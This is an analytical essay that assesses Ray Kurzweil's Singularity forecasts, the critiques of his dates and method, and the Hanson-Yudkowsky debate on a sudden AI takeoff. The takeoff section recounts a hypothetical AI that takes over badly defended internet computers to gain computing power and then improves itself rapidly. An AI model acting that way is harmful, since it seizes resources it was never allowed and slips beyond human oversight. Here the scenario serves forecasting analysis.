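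However, different authors can share a bias. People know and care more about the recent past, so almost any list of important events will get denser towards the present. The line is also too steep to fit Kurzweil's account. At both ends of his chart, the gap to the next event is about half of the time left before the present. If that pattern continued exactly, infinitely many milestones would occur in the last moments before the year in which he drew the chart. This growth is hyperbolic rather than exponential, and it puts the singularity in about 2005.

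Modis himself became a critic. He argues that natural growth follows S-curves, which look exponential in their early part. His milestones could lie on an S-curve too, in which case the pace of change is near its peak and will start to fall. Kurzweil accepts the S-curve for each technology but thinks the ceiling for computation as a whole is extraordinarily high. He cites the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated that the laws of physics would allow a one-kilogram computer to perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. This is a good reason to think the limit is far away, but not to think that progress towards it will keep its pace. The lower half of an S-curve fits past data as well as an exponential does.

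Kurzweil's measure of overall progress has a similar problem. He says that the rate at which people adopt fundamentally new methods doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. By the same measure, the twentieth century saw about twenty such years of progress, and the world would match that between 2000 and 2014. Nobody can strictly refute him without an agreed unit of progress, but few people would say that the smartphones and social media of those fourteen years represent as much progress as the twentieth century's aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear weapons and computers.

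### The brain and the date 2029

Kurzweil derives the date for human-level AI from separate estimates for hardware and software. For hardware, he estimates how much computation a brain does. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. In 2005 he used 10¹⁶ as a cautious figure for reproducing what the brain does, and 10¹⁹ for simulating every neuron in detail. In *Questions and Answers*, a summary for readers of the book, he expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ around 2010 and $1,000 to buy that much computation by 2020.

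Kurzweil was right about supercomputers, since Japan's K computer reached the speed he predicted in 2011. He was wrong about what $1,000 would buy. According to Epoch AI's average, $1,000 spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ eight-bit operations a second, less than a fiftieth of what he had predicted for 2020. An eight-bit operation may not be quite what he meant by a calculation, but no reasonable conversion accounts for the whole difference.

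Kurzweil always thought that software was needed as well as hardware, and he expected it to come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain, which means working out its principles of operation and building machines that use them. He wrote that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year and that researchers already had working models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He expected that tiny robots in the capillaries would eventually scan the brain from inside. He predicted models of every region by the mid-2020s. He also predicted, and has bet, that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires it to converse so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person.

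Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked the software half in 2011. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs their argument in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*. It lists three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate one, or build something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration in neuroscience. Allen and Greaves expected progress to slow instead, because of what they called the "complexity brake". In a passage that The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) reprints, they argue that the more closely researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find, so the work gets harder as knowledge accumulates.

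Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read the book. He argued that most of the detail neuroscientists see in the brain must come from the repeated use of much simpler design principles, with a good deal of randomness. His reason was that the human genome holds about 800 million bytes, or 30 to 100 million after compression, roughly a hundred million times less than it would take to describe all the connections in an adult brain. Kurzweil also thinks that working scientists are too close to their difficulties to extrapolate well. In 1990, biochemists had spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and thought the rest would take a century, but it took about thirteen years.

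The genome limits the length of the instructions for building a brain, but not the difficulty of working out what they produce, because that depends on chemistry and development that the genome doesn't contain full information about. The sequencing project is a better precedent for collecting data than for understanding it. Kurzweil expected biotechnology to overcome most major diseases during the 2010s. Biologists had the sequence by then, but most of those diseases are still common.

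Allen and Greaves have been right so far about brain science. The mid-2020s have passed, and neuroscientists are nowhere near a working model of the whole human brain. But AI arrived without one. Today's leading AI systems are built on large language models, neural networks that learn by predicting text from an enormous body of human writing. Their designers borrowed a very loose idea of the neuron and almost nothing from brain scans. This is the third of Allen's three routes, which starts from scratch. Cannon (2011) had objected in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that the Singularity does not require understanding, because people could scan and simulate a brain they did not understand. His conclusion has held up much better than his example, since AI has advanced without a working model of the brain, but not by simulating one.

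In a paragraph of the 2001 essay, just before he turns to the brain as the "most compelling scenario", Kurzweil suggests training massively parallel neural networks to understand language. He thought that by the 2010s they would be able to read for themselves, and that people could then have them read all of the world's literature. This is a remarkably good description of how language models came about, and the date he gave was only slightly early.

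So his broader claim, that enough computing power would bring the software along with it, looks stronger than it did in 2011, but his argument for the date looks weaker. Brain scanning gave him a measurable trend with an end point, a model of every brain region, so he could extend the trend to estimate when it would get there. Language models have no such end point, and nobody knows in advance how much training will produce a given ability, so the figure of 10¹⁶ calculations a second no longer corresponds to a particular level of ability. Given what AI systems can already do, 2029 may still turn out to be about right, even though Kurzweil's reasons for choosing it were largely wrong.

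### The calculation for 2045

In Kurzweil's account, human-level AI is only a precursor to the Singularity. He dates the Singularity by comparing the new computing power produced each year with the combined computing power of all human brains. Ten billion people at 10¹⁶ calculations per second each give a total of 10²⁶ calculations per second. He expected annual spending on computing to reach $10¹² by 2030. That is a billion times $1,000, so a year's output is a billion times the computing power that $1,000 buys.

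| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations a second that $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Spending on computing in a year | $10¹² | $10¹² |
| Calculations a second from a year's new machines | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| Compared with all human brains | equal | a billion times as much |

Kurzweil sets the date of the Singularity at 2045 because he expects the new machines to profoundly expand human intelligence in the mid-2040s. He says they will not yet do so in the early 2030s.

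Between the two columns, the computing power that $1,000 buys rises a billionfold, which takes 30 doublings. If the early 2030s means 2032, those doublings must happen in the 13 years to 2045, so price-performance must double about every five months, or grow almost fivefold each year. Kurzweil usually assumes a doubling every year, which he notes takes thirty years to produce a factor of a billion. At that rate, starting from 2032, the Singularity would arrive in about 2062.

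Kurzweil's double exponential does not make up the difference. The curve he fitted in 2001 rises only about 160,000-fold between 2032 and 2045, and its doubling time is still around eight months at the end. It reaches 10²⁶ for $1,000 in 2049, the date he gave in that essay, because it starts from a higher point. Part of the problem is that 10¹⁷ is oddly low for the early 2030s. Elsewhere in the book, $1,000 buys the capacity of a thousand brains by 2030, or 10¹⁹, and he adds that specialised chips and the use of idle computers could raise the figure to 10²⁰. From there he would need only 20 doublings, one about every eight months.

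The measured rate of improvement is a much bigger problem. At 49% a year, a 180-fold improvement takes about 13 years and a billionfold improvement takes 52, or between 41 and 67 across Epoch AI's range for the rate. Starting from the chips of 2025, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ eight-bit operations a second in the early 2040s and 10²⁶ in the 2090s, if such a trend could last that long.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, the computing power used to train leading language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020, almost exactly the pace that Kurzweil's date of 2045 requires. But most of that growth comes from buying more chips and running them for longer. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, and performance per dollar grows 49% a year, so spending must be rising by about two-thirds annually. If that continued,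 yearly spending on AI chips would exceed the present output of the world economy in about twelve years. Kurzweil's table holds spending constant, so the growth from higher spending comes on top of what he projected, but it will end.

Better software is the most promising basis for defending Kurzweil's date of 2045, though he did not make this argument himself. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering falls five- to tenfold a year, far faster than the price of chips. If better programs keep reducing the computation that a human-level mind needs, the same hardware can run more minds, and a billionfold expansion could come much sooner than the 2090s. However, part of the fall in price comes from competition between suppliers, who can cut their profit margins only so far. Getting last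 year's performance more cheaply is also not the same as getting a billion times as much useful thought.

### Why a billion?

Kurzweil's date can be questioned even if all his figures are correct. AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, asks why the Singularity should come when the machines built in a year have a billion times the capacity of humanity, rather than when they equal it. A world that adds another human race's worth of thinking power every year would already be very strange. AI Impacts suggests that the billionfold figure might make sense as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should have happened.

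An exponential curve has no point that could serve as the threshold. Kurzweil writes of a "knee of the curve" where growth becomes noticeable, but the position of that bend depends on how the axes are scaled.

Kurzweil also gives another criterion, that the Singularity comes when unenhanced people can no longer follow what machines are doing. He expects machines that match people to gain access to their own designs and improve themselves in ever faster cycles. This is a sensible definition, but no step in his calculation connects it with a factor of a billion, and the Singularity in this sense could well come earlier. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times as intelligent as today's and thinking a thousand times as fast, for whom one year would be like a millennium. If human-level machines arrive in 2029 and then "soar past" people, as he says they must, he needs to explain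 why they would take sixteen years to reach that stage. Someone who believes in Good's intelligence explosion would expect a much shorter interval.

In 2001, Kurzweil defended his method by saying that even errors of several orders of magnitude would shift his dates by only a few years. That holds if computing power doubles every five months, since a thousandfold error in the threshold would then shift the date by a little over four years. At the measured rate of doubling, the same error would shift it by about 17 years.

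AI Impacts also lists some smaller gaps. Kurzweil counts the computers made in a year when he should count all those in use, though this matters little if computers last only a few years. He also points to advantages that machines have over brains, such as accurate memory and the ability to run at full capacity, without showing that machines are better overall.

### Technologies that did not accelerate

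The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied to the book with *The Singularity Is Far*. He doesn't call superintelligence impossible, but he thinks it is less likely within a century than enthusiasts suppose, and that the prospect of it doesn't excuse anyone from worrying about war, poverty and the climate. He sees dramatic change over the past hundred years, but also fields, such as transport and energy, where progress seems to have slowed. Airliners in 2026 fly no faster than those of the 1960s.

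*Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* includes the broader criticism that Kurzweil selected examples that fit his law and left out technologies that broke it. It also includes the fair response that this criticism is not very useful unless the critic names some of those technologies. Aaronson does give such examples.

Kurzweil says that the law applies to all technology but that only information technologies have clear enough measures to chart it precisely. He then argues that everything of value is becoming an information technology. He predicted that by the 2020s desktop machines would assemble almost any product from cheap materials, molecule by molecule, and that cheap solar panels built the same way would supply the world's energy. If that had happened, aeroplanes and houses might now be improving as fast as computers. Solar panels have become very cheap, but ordinary factories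 make them, and the desktop assemblers do not exist. Without them, his curve describes only computing and a few neighbouring fields, and he has not shown that the rest of the economy must follow at a similar pace.

### His forecasting record

Kurzweil often cites his record as evidence for his method, and he has had some impressive successes. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did so in 1997. In 2010 he reviewed the 147 predictions for 2009 that he had made in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He judged 115 entirely correct and another 12 essentially correct, most of which had come true a year or two late, and so gave himself a score of 86%. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) compares this score with much lower independent estimates.

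Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had volunteers grade the same book's forecasts for 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false. They rated about 42% as true or weakly true. When he repeated the exercise with the forecasts for 2019, the share fell to about a quarter, and the volunteers rated roughly half as plainly false.

The same forecasts can score 86% or 42% depending on what the grader counts as correct. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 computers would disappear, glasses and contact lenses would write images directly onto the retina, people would have fast wireless internet everywhere and always, and visiting a website would mean entering a virtual environment. By 2009, fast wireless was common in rich countries but far from universal, and a few laboratories had retinal displays. A grader who counts prototypes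 or trends in the right direction can mark most of this correct, but one who looks at how ordinary people lived in 2009 will mark most of it wrong. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* makes this complaint about his forecasts.

When Kurzweil is wrong, he tends to be right about what will become possible but to expect it too soon, especially when it involves bodies, materials or people's habits. In 2003 the biologist James Watson predicted that within fifty years there would be drugs that let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil said five to ten years. Semaglutide, the first highly effective weight-loss drug of the current generation, received US approval for weight loss in 2021, and it works mainly by making people want to eat less. Kurzweil was too early and had the wrong mechanism, but he was much closer than Watson.

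## Did Kurzweil move from a single event to a gradual process?

Kurzweil's statements between 1999 and 2025 do not support the common claim that he first predicted a single dramatic event in 2045 and later softened it into a gradual merger of people and machines. Since at least 2001 he has described the Singularity as both an event and a process, sometimes in the same text. He has also kept to nearly the same two dates, 2029 for human-level AI and the mid-2040s for the Singularity, though some of his other numbers have changed a lot. He has never satisfactorily explained why it should take sixteen years to get from human-level AI to the Singularity.

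### Before 2005

The largest change in Kurzweil's thinking came in the 1990s. In *The Singularity*, a talk that the website Edge published in March 2001, he recalled that his book *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) ended with machines matching human intelligence somewhere between 2020 and 2050. He kept that time frame, but *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) went on to ask what life would be like afterwards. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil says that the 1999 book predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The 1999 book also described humans merging with machines. *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, The New Republic's review of the 2024 book, quotes a passage from 1999 in which body and brain "will become enhanced together".

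Kurzweil used his most abrupt language in the 2001 talk, where he said that change would become so rapid that there "appears to be a rupture in the fabric of human history". He expected this just before the middle of the century. But he began the same talk by calling the Singularity a merger between human and machine intelligence, which people would achieve by sending billions of tiny robots through the bloodstream into the brain. He thought that people who chose to stay biological would hardly notice it, except that machines would seem to be their "transcendent servants". The word "appears" helps to reconcile this with a rupture. The law of accelerating returns, which Kurzweil set out in his essay of the same year, describes exponential growth with no jump in it, so the rupture could only be in how the change would look.

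### The conversation with Vinge

In June 2002, Gardner Dozois, the editor of *Asimov's Science Fiction*, hosted the online *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002). When Dozois asked how far off the Singularity was, Kurzweil wanted to define it first. He expected "strong AI", which he described as AI capable of passing the Turing test, by 2029. It would then far surpass people, because computing power would keep growing and machines could copy their knowledge directly to one another. "But that's not the Singularity", he added. Strong AI was only the means for technology to keep growing exponentially. Together with nanotechnology and other trends, it would seem to "tear the fabric of human understanding" by around the mid-2040s.

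He then said, much as Lorrey had in 1998, that someone who merged with the technology could keep up and would see no rip in the fabric. Vinge agreed and credited the point to the roboticist Hans Moravec, adding that the transition could be "pretty unknowable" to anyone with only human intellect. Vinge and Kurzweil hardly differed on what the change would look like.

Yudkowsky, who was in the audience, asked how Kurzweil reconciled superintelligent AI in 2029 with a Singularity that would not begin to tear the fabric of human understanding until 2040. Kurzweil replied that a machine passing the Turing test would not immediately have that effect. He said exponential growth had to continue, people had to create many more such intelligences, and these had to evolve into "true super intelligences" and combine with nanotechnology. All this had to mature, which would "take a bit longer".

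Kurzweil gave no durations, so his answer doesn't explain why the wait should be about sixteen years rather than two or fifty. He also changed the starting point. Earlier in the conversation, he had said that the machines of 2029 would pass the test and "thereby" soar past human intelligence, but now he included superintelligence among the things that needed more time. Dozois suggested that if the AIs were the ones becoming superintelligent, maybe they would have the Singularity and "not the rest of us". This was probably the best objection of the evening, but neither guest responded to it.

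Kurzweil's other answers described a process as gradual as any he has described since. He told a programmer who wanted to help that the Singularity emerges from "many thousands of smaller advances on many fronts". When asked whether people would notice it happening, he said that life would seem progressively more exciting. Vinge, by contrast, thought the second and third generations of the new technology might follow within weeks.

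Yudkowsky also asked what the two men would say to the first team to enhance a human or build a self-improving AI. Kurzweil didn't think the threshold was "that clear cut". He said that enhanced humans already existed, as did AI that improved itself within narrow limits, and that those limits would widen over time. Vinge repeated his warning about arms races.

### Ordinary progress under another name?

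A few days later, Yudkowsky (2002), in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, told a mailing list that he found the answer about 2029 bizarre. At a recent conference, he had asked Kurzweil why AIs thinking a million times as fast as people wouldn't speed up technology, and had heard a second bizarre answer, that this was another reason to expect Moore's law to remain on course. Yudkowsky concluded that what Kurzweil called the Singularity was "the ordinary progress of technology", in which industry produces AI, then superhuman AI, then links between brains and computers, and none of these changes how fast the next one arrives. For Yudkowsky, the Singularity was whatever grows out of minds smarter than ours, and industry mattered only because it led up to them.

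Yudkowsky also objected that the curves leave nothing for anyone to do. Saying that an action would make a good outcome more likely implies that the outcome could go wrong without it, and he thought Kurzweil took every such suggestion as an attack on his forecast.

"Ordinary" is a nearly accurate description of the cause, but it is unfair to the results, since Kurzweil expects people to rebuild their own brains. His answer about Moore's law also has a better defence than Yudkowsky allowed. If each improvement in computers is harder to find than the last, keeping the doubling time constant takes more and more research, which AI researchers could supply. But the growth in research effort would have to match the growth in difficulty remarkably well. The human research workforce grows slowly, while a workforce of AIs could double every year and think much faster too. Kurzweil gives no reason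 to expect research to become far harder exactly when researchers become abundant, which would have to happen for the curve to look the same before and after 2029.

Kurzweil's argument that the machines need time to multiply explains only part of the gap. The first human-level AI, if it filled a whole supercomputer, would add just one mind to the billions of human ones. However, in the 2001 talk he expected the total capacity of machines to overtake that of all human brains around 2030. Machines would then have enough capacity to run billions of human-level AIs, and if that capacity doubled every year, it would be a thousand times greater by 2040.

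The best defence of the gap is that Kurzweil's Singularity requires people to join the machines, so its date depends on the slowest step in joining them. Engineers have to invent robots small enough to travel through the brain's capillaries, doctors have to test them on people, and regulators have to approve them. Faster thinking speeds up some of this work, but it does not make a volunteer's body respond sooner. Losey (2024), in *Ray Kurzweil’s New Book*, reports that Kurzweil gives a version of this defence in the book's closing dialogue with an imagined critic, Cassandra, where he concedes that the US Food and Drug Administration could delay the robots and says this is why he predicted the 2040s. This reason is sensible, but it doesn't appear in his 2002 answer, and he weakened it after the book came out. MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025) reports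 that he forecast in an October 2025 lecture that simulated "digital trials" will replace human ones.

This defence makes the two dates consistent, but if AI is far beyond human ability by the early 2030s and people merge with it only in 2045, then for a decade or more the most capable minds on Earth will be machines that nobody has merged with. The Singularity as Vinge and Yudkowsky understand it would be over before Kurzweil's was complete. Cassandra similarly suggests that AI might find people too slow to deal with and do everything itself. According to Losey, Kurzweil answers that people could keep up for a while with fully immersive virtual reality, until the robots are ready. But virtual reality changes what reaches the brain, which would still think at its old speed.

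The defence also fits only one of his definitions. *So what is the singularity?* (Kurzweil, 2005), a dialogue about his ideas, uses the other, in which the Singularity comes when unenhanced people can no longer follow technical progress. That could happen without anyone merging with machines, so slow drug regulation would not postpone it.

J. Storrs Hall, a writer on nanotechnology, saw a related weakness. In The Futurist's *Runaway Artificial Intelligence?* (2006), he said that Kurzweil "finesses" the problem of runaway AI by assuming that people will pattern the machines on human brains, with human values built in. Kurzweil expected the tiny robots that would scan the brain to connect people to AI as well, so he naturally expected AI and the merger within a couple of decades of each other. Hall thought that AI built from ordinary software would arrive well before scans of individual neurons.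 He was right about the order, since AI in 2026 proves famous theorems and the robots do not exist. Unless AI speeds up nanotechnology enormously, the gap between superhuman AI and any merger could be much longer than sixteen years.

### Kelly's objection and Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, defined the Singularity as "a future period". It also called the Singularity "an era", described merging as its essence, and dated it to 2045. An era can begin in a particular year, so the date is consistent with the definition, but a smooth curve raises the question of why the era should begin in that year.

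Kevin Kelly, who writes about technology, argued that the question has no answer. His essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, on his website The Technium, starts from the fact that an exponential curve has no special point, so it seems to shoot upwards wherever the chart ends. Kelly wrote that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then.

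Kelly also used Kurzweil's own chart of milestones. The journalist Kevin Drum had extended the chart's line to about 2005, and the extended line put the Singularity in the present.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called this extension "utterly invalid". He said that a straight line can be extended only if the time axis is ordinary and the other axis is logarithmic, and even then only if new technologies are available to keep the growth going. He was right about the milestones chart, because its time axis is logarithmic. On a logarithmic scale of years before the present, the step from ten years ago to one year ago takes up as much room as the step from a billion years ago to a hundred million. The present is infinitely far to the right, and future dates have no place on the chart. But Kurzweil then said that such charts were meant only to show that change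 had accelerated. If so, they don't support 2045 in particular, and the date has to come from other trends, mainly the one in computing.

Kurzweil accepted that exponential growth is smooth and looks the same everywhere on the curve, but he replied that its effects differ. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 and then 40,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the network doubled twice again, from 10 million nodes to 20 million and then 40 million, and this changed the lives of a great many people. This is a good answer to Kelly, because the world may have a special point even if the curve doesn't, such as the number of people who could use a network. But the network example also has a ceiling, since a network of 80 million nodes that kept doubling every year would within seven years have more nodes than there are people.

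Kurzweil ended by agreeing with Kelly that the Singularity "is not a discrete event". This is weak evidence that he changed his mind. Kelly's essay ends with almost the same words, so Kurzweil was accepting his critic's phrase. He went on to explain that he was ruling out a single point of infinite growth, which his exponential model had never implied. He still called the growth "explosive and transformative".

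Kelly and Kurzweil disagreed about what living through the change would be like. Kelly thought that nobody would notice it while it was happening. He imagined cavemen around a fire who have started to talk but refuse to believe it, and he expected the next hundred years to seem ordinary. Kurzweil had said in 2002 that the acceleration was already palpable.

Kelly also doubted that people are clever enough to start the process. A chimpanzee is far more intelligent than an ant but cannot build a mind better than its own. People might be in the same position, in which case greater intelligence might have to evolve slowly. Kurzweil answered that chimpanzees lack the brains and thumbs to create technology, whereas people had already modelled parts of their own brains. That modelling shows that people have started on the task, but not that they can finish it.

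### The statements of 2024 and 2025

*The Singularity is Nearer* suggests that Kurzweil has not come to think of the Singularity as purely gradual. On its first page, he describes people expanding their brains with virtual neurons in the cloud, and writes, "This event is what I mean by the Singularity." He also says that in the early 2020s the world entered the "sharply steepening part of the exponential curve", although he had agreed with Kelly eighteen years earlier that an exponential has no such part. According to Losey, Kurzweil expects the arrival of AGI to look like a "sudden explosion of knowledge" that takes AI to a "profoundly superhuman" level. The New Republic quotes a passage about "foom", a joking name among AI theorists for runaway self-improvement, in which Kurzweil says that removing people from AI development will bring "stunning rates of progress".

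The same book also gives a gradual timetable. It predicts that people and machines will begin to merge once AI passes the Turing test in 2029. During the 2030s, people will connect the upper layers of their brains to the cloud, and by then the artificial part of a mind will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. By 2045 the expansion will be "many millions-fold". In his 2025 lecture, Kurzweil also gave 2045 as the date by which people will have "fully merged with AI". He expects the changes to continue after that, since Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* quotes him as expecting people to rebuild their bodies and brains in the 2040s and 2050s. So the later Kurzweil expects a nearly sudden change for machines and a gradual one for people, and he uses "Singularity" to mean the change in people.

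Kurzweil called the Singularity a merger with machines in 2001, told Dozois in 2002 that "we will evolve into the machines", and made merging its essence in 2005. Communications of the ACM's *Three AI Futures* is therefore wrong to claim that he "modifies his idea" in the 2024 book, from a takeover by superintelligent machines to a merger with them. The New Republic is right that his 2045 date has not changed. It also describes the Singularity as Kurzweil's name for Good's intelligence explosion, but he had separated the two by 2002, when he said that strong AI was not the Singularity. This confusion may be the source of the claim that he changed his mind, because a reader who expects an intelligence explosion and finds a slow merger will naturally think he has retreated.

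### What did change

Kurzweil now pays more attention to AI's uneven progress from skill to skill. In 2024 he wrote that the leading systems were gaining abilities in many domains, and that some of the steps seemed sudden. In October 2014, for example, the MIT scientist Tomaso Poggio thought a machine that could describe the content of an image was at least two decades away, but Google demonstrated one the next month. Kurzweil also notes that a machine has to match people at their best skills to pass a Turing test. By then it will be far better than the best humans in most fields and will have to hide this, because solving every mathematics problem instantly, for example, would reveal that it was a machine. Progress towards passing the test is therefore gradual, but it ends on a particular day, when a machine gains the last skill it needs.

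The idea was already in Kurzweil's earlier work. In both 2002 and 2005 he cited hundreds of examples of "narrow AI", which matches or beats people at one task. He has emphasized the idea more since then, which makes the gap harder to defend. If AI exceeds the best humans in most fields by 2029, much of its effect on research should come before then.

His threshold for human-level AI also varies. Losey takes the 2024 book to require a machine as good as the top experts in every field, and thinks this is why Kurzweil kept 2029 when others were predicting 2025 or 2026. In a June interview, *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (Science Friday, 2024), he described AGI as a computer that can do anything a human can do. He said it would probably come before 2029 but did not move the Singularity earlier than 2045, so the gap between the two would grow.

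The numbers moved more than the theory did:

| | 2001 talk | 2005 dialogue | 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | by about 2030 | by the end of the 2020s | 2029 |
| The Singularity | just before 2050 | 2045 | 2045 |
| Size of the expansion | a million times as many connections in a brain | one year's machines a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence | a person's intelligence multiplied a millionfold |
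| Calculations a second in a brain | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ | about 10¹², in one interview |
| Doubling time of computing per dollar | one year | about one year | about sixteen months |

Kurzweil may not have lowered his estimate of the brain's computing power. He told Science Friday that he had put human ability at "about a trillion calculations per second", which is ten thousand times less than his 2005 figure of 10¹⁶. But he was describing a chart that shows calculations per second per dollar. If he meant a trillion per dollar, then $10,000 would buy 10¹⁶, the same as his earlier estimate. In 2006 he had given a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ and said he used the top of it to be cautious.

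The change from a billion to a million is harder to explain away. Although the billion in the table compares a year's machines with all of humanity, and the million compares an enhanced person with an ordinary one, Kurzweil has used the billion for people too. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as saying that by 2045 "we will multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with AI. His current figure for the same date is a thousandth of that.

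Kurzweil's own data show slower growth than he had assumed. In 2024 he wrote that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. That is between 13 and 14 doublings in about eighteen years, or one every sixteen months. Yearly doubling would have produced a factor of about 260,000. He nevertheless concluded that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". At one doubling every sixteen months, a billionfold increase takes forty years instead of thirty, and a millionfold increase takes about twenty-seven. He does not say that he lowered the target for this reason, but with growth this slow, he would have to lower it to keep the date.

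## The case for a sudden takeoff

Kurzweil's timetable leaves sixteen years between human-level AI and the Singularity. People who expect a sudden takeoff think the interval will be far shorter, because by then AI will be doing the research that improves AI. Yudkowsky made the best-known case for this in late 2008, in a debate with Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and includes a transcript of a second, live debate from 2011.

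Yudkowsky thought that some AI would probably undergo a "fast, local increase in capability". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes a passage in which "fast" means weeks or hours, and "local" means that one AI leaves everything else behind, instead of the whole economy advancing together. Such an AI could soon deliver technology that would take people decades to develop. Near the end of the debate, however, Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still hold if the takeoff took two years, which Vinge would have called a soft takeoff.

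### Yudkowsky's reasons

People and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, by Yudkowsky's figure, and their ancestors separated only a few million years ago. Their brains have broadly similar anatomy, but only people built a technological civilisation. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) took this as a hint that a few final changes to a mind's design can make it enormously more powerful. If so, an AI might also go from mediocre to superb in one step.

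He called this only a light suggestion. A few million years is long enough for many adaptations, and he guessed that each had made the next more valuable. In his account, apes that modelled one another's minds became better at modelling their own, which helped with language. Language led to politics, which rewarded those who could outwit their rivals. If so, many changes built on one another and no single one was decisive. The comparison is good evidence that a small difference in design can matter a great deal, but, like Vinge's appeal to the rise of humans, it is poor evidence about how fast a takeoff would be.

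Yudkowsky also expected an AI to find resources that people had left unused. He imagined one that runs on a thousand processors and would need fifty years to make the improvements it has already planned. It then takes over badly defended computers on the internet, or rents some. Even if ten thousand times as much computing power makes it only ten times as fast, those improvements would take five years instead of fifty, and every later improvement would run on far more hardware. Speed might be another unused resource. A processor in 2008 took two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires about a hundred times a second. If programmers had merely failed to work out how to use that speed for thinking, the first to succeed would suddenly make high-grade thought run at computer speed.

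This argument was more persuasive in 2008, when AI researchers used a tiny share of the world's computers. Developers in 2026 train and run AI on all the suitable chips they can get, so a new system would have much less idle hardware to take over. The system could still benefit from hardware that now does other work.

Yudkowsky thought the most important reason to expect a sudden takeoff was that an AI could improve the intelligence it uses to make improvements. He compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond instead of spending it. People have invented writing, science and computers, but they have never been able to use these inventions to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could make equivalent changes to itself. He expected the real explosion to start when an AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite the standard textbook, though a more primitive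 cascade of self-improvement might bring it to that point.

He concluded that the process would either peter out or explode. A gentle takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he compared to flying through a keyhole. He thought it would be "really odd" for Moore's law to keep its usual pace once the improving computers were doing the research, an objection he had also put to Kurzweil. He also argued that human time scales have no special significance for machines. At two billion steps a second, a week is about 10¹⁵ steps and a century about 10¹⁹, which is a narrow part of the range of possible takeoff speeds.

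One reader objected that an AI would initially develop on human time scales, because people would do all the early work, perhaps for many years, and would keep making its parts for some time afterwards. This is a good reason to doubt that the speed of the whole process is a random draw from all possible speeds, but it is a weaker objection to a sudden final stage.

### Hanson's many small innovations

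Hanson agreed that machines would eventually do most of the world's thinking, but doubted that one small project could get far ahead of everyone else. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer whose team invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart understood what was coming long before most people, and his skilled team was working on the kind of self-improvement that is supposed to cause a sudden takeoff. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

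Hanson's explanation was that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools, such as the mouse, left their users' brains unchanged, whereas an AI could give itself something comparable to a larger prefrontal cortex.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether rivals could copy an AI's improvements. Hanson said that chimpanzees could not copy the innovations in human brains because useful genes rarely cross between species, but that ideas do spread between companies and countries, so pioneers seldom keep a large lead. Yudkowsky replied that people could not install an AI's better algorithms in their own heads. Hanson asked why other AIs couldn't install them, and complained that he was still waiting for a clear argument. In 2011 Yudkowsky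 answered that AI projects shared so little of their work that they resembled separate species.

Later developments count against that view. Nearly every leading language model uses the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and many firms have contributed improvements to it. But Hanson seems to have underestimated what a few general methods can do. In its notes from a conversation with him, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2016) responded that it was more plausible that a few insights would let an AI quickly learn how to improve in many areas than that they would directly improve its performance in all of them. The resulting system could be as complicated as Hanson expected without people having to build in each part. Language models fit this description fairly well. They learn law, chemistry and programming by much the same procedure,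 although making it work has taken many teams, a lot of engineering and an enormous amount of data.

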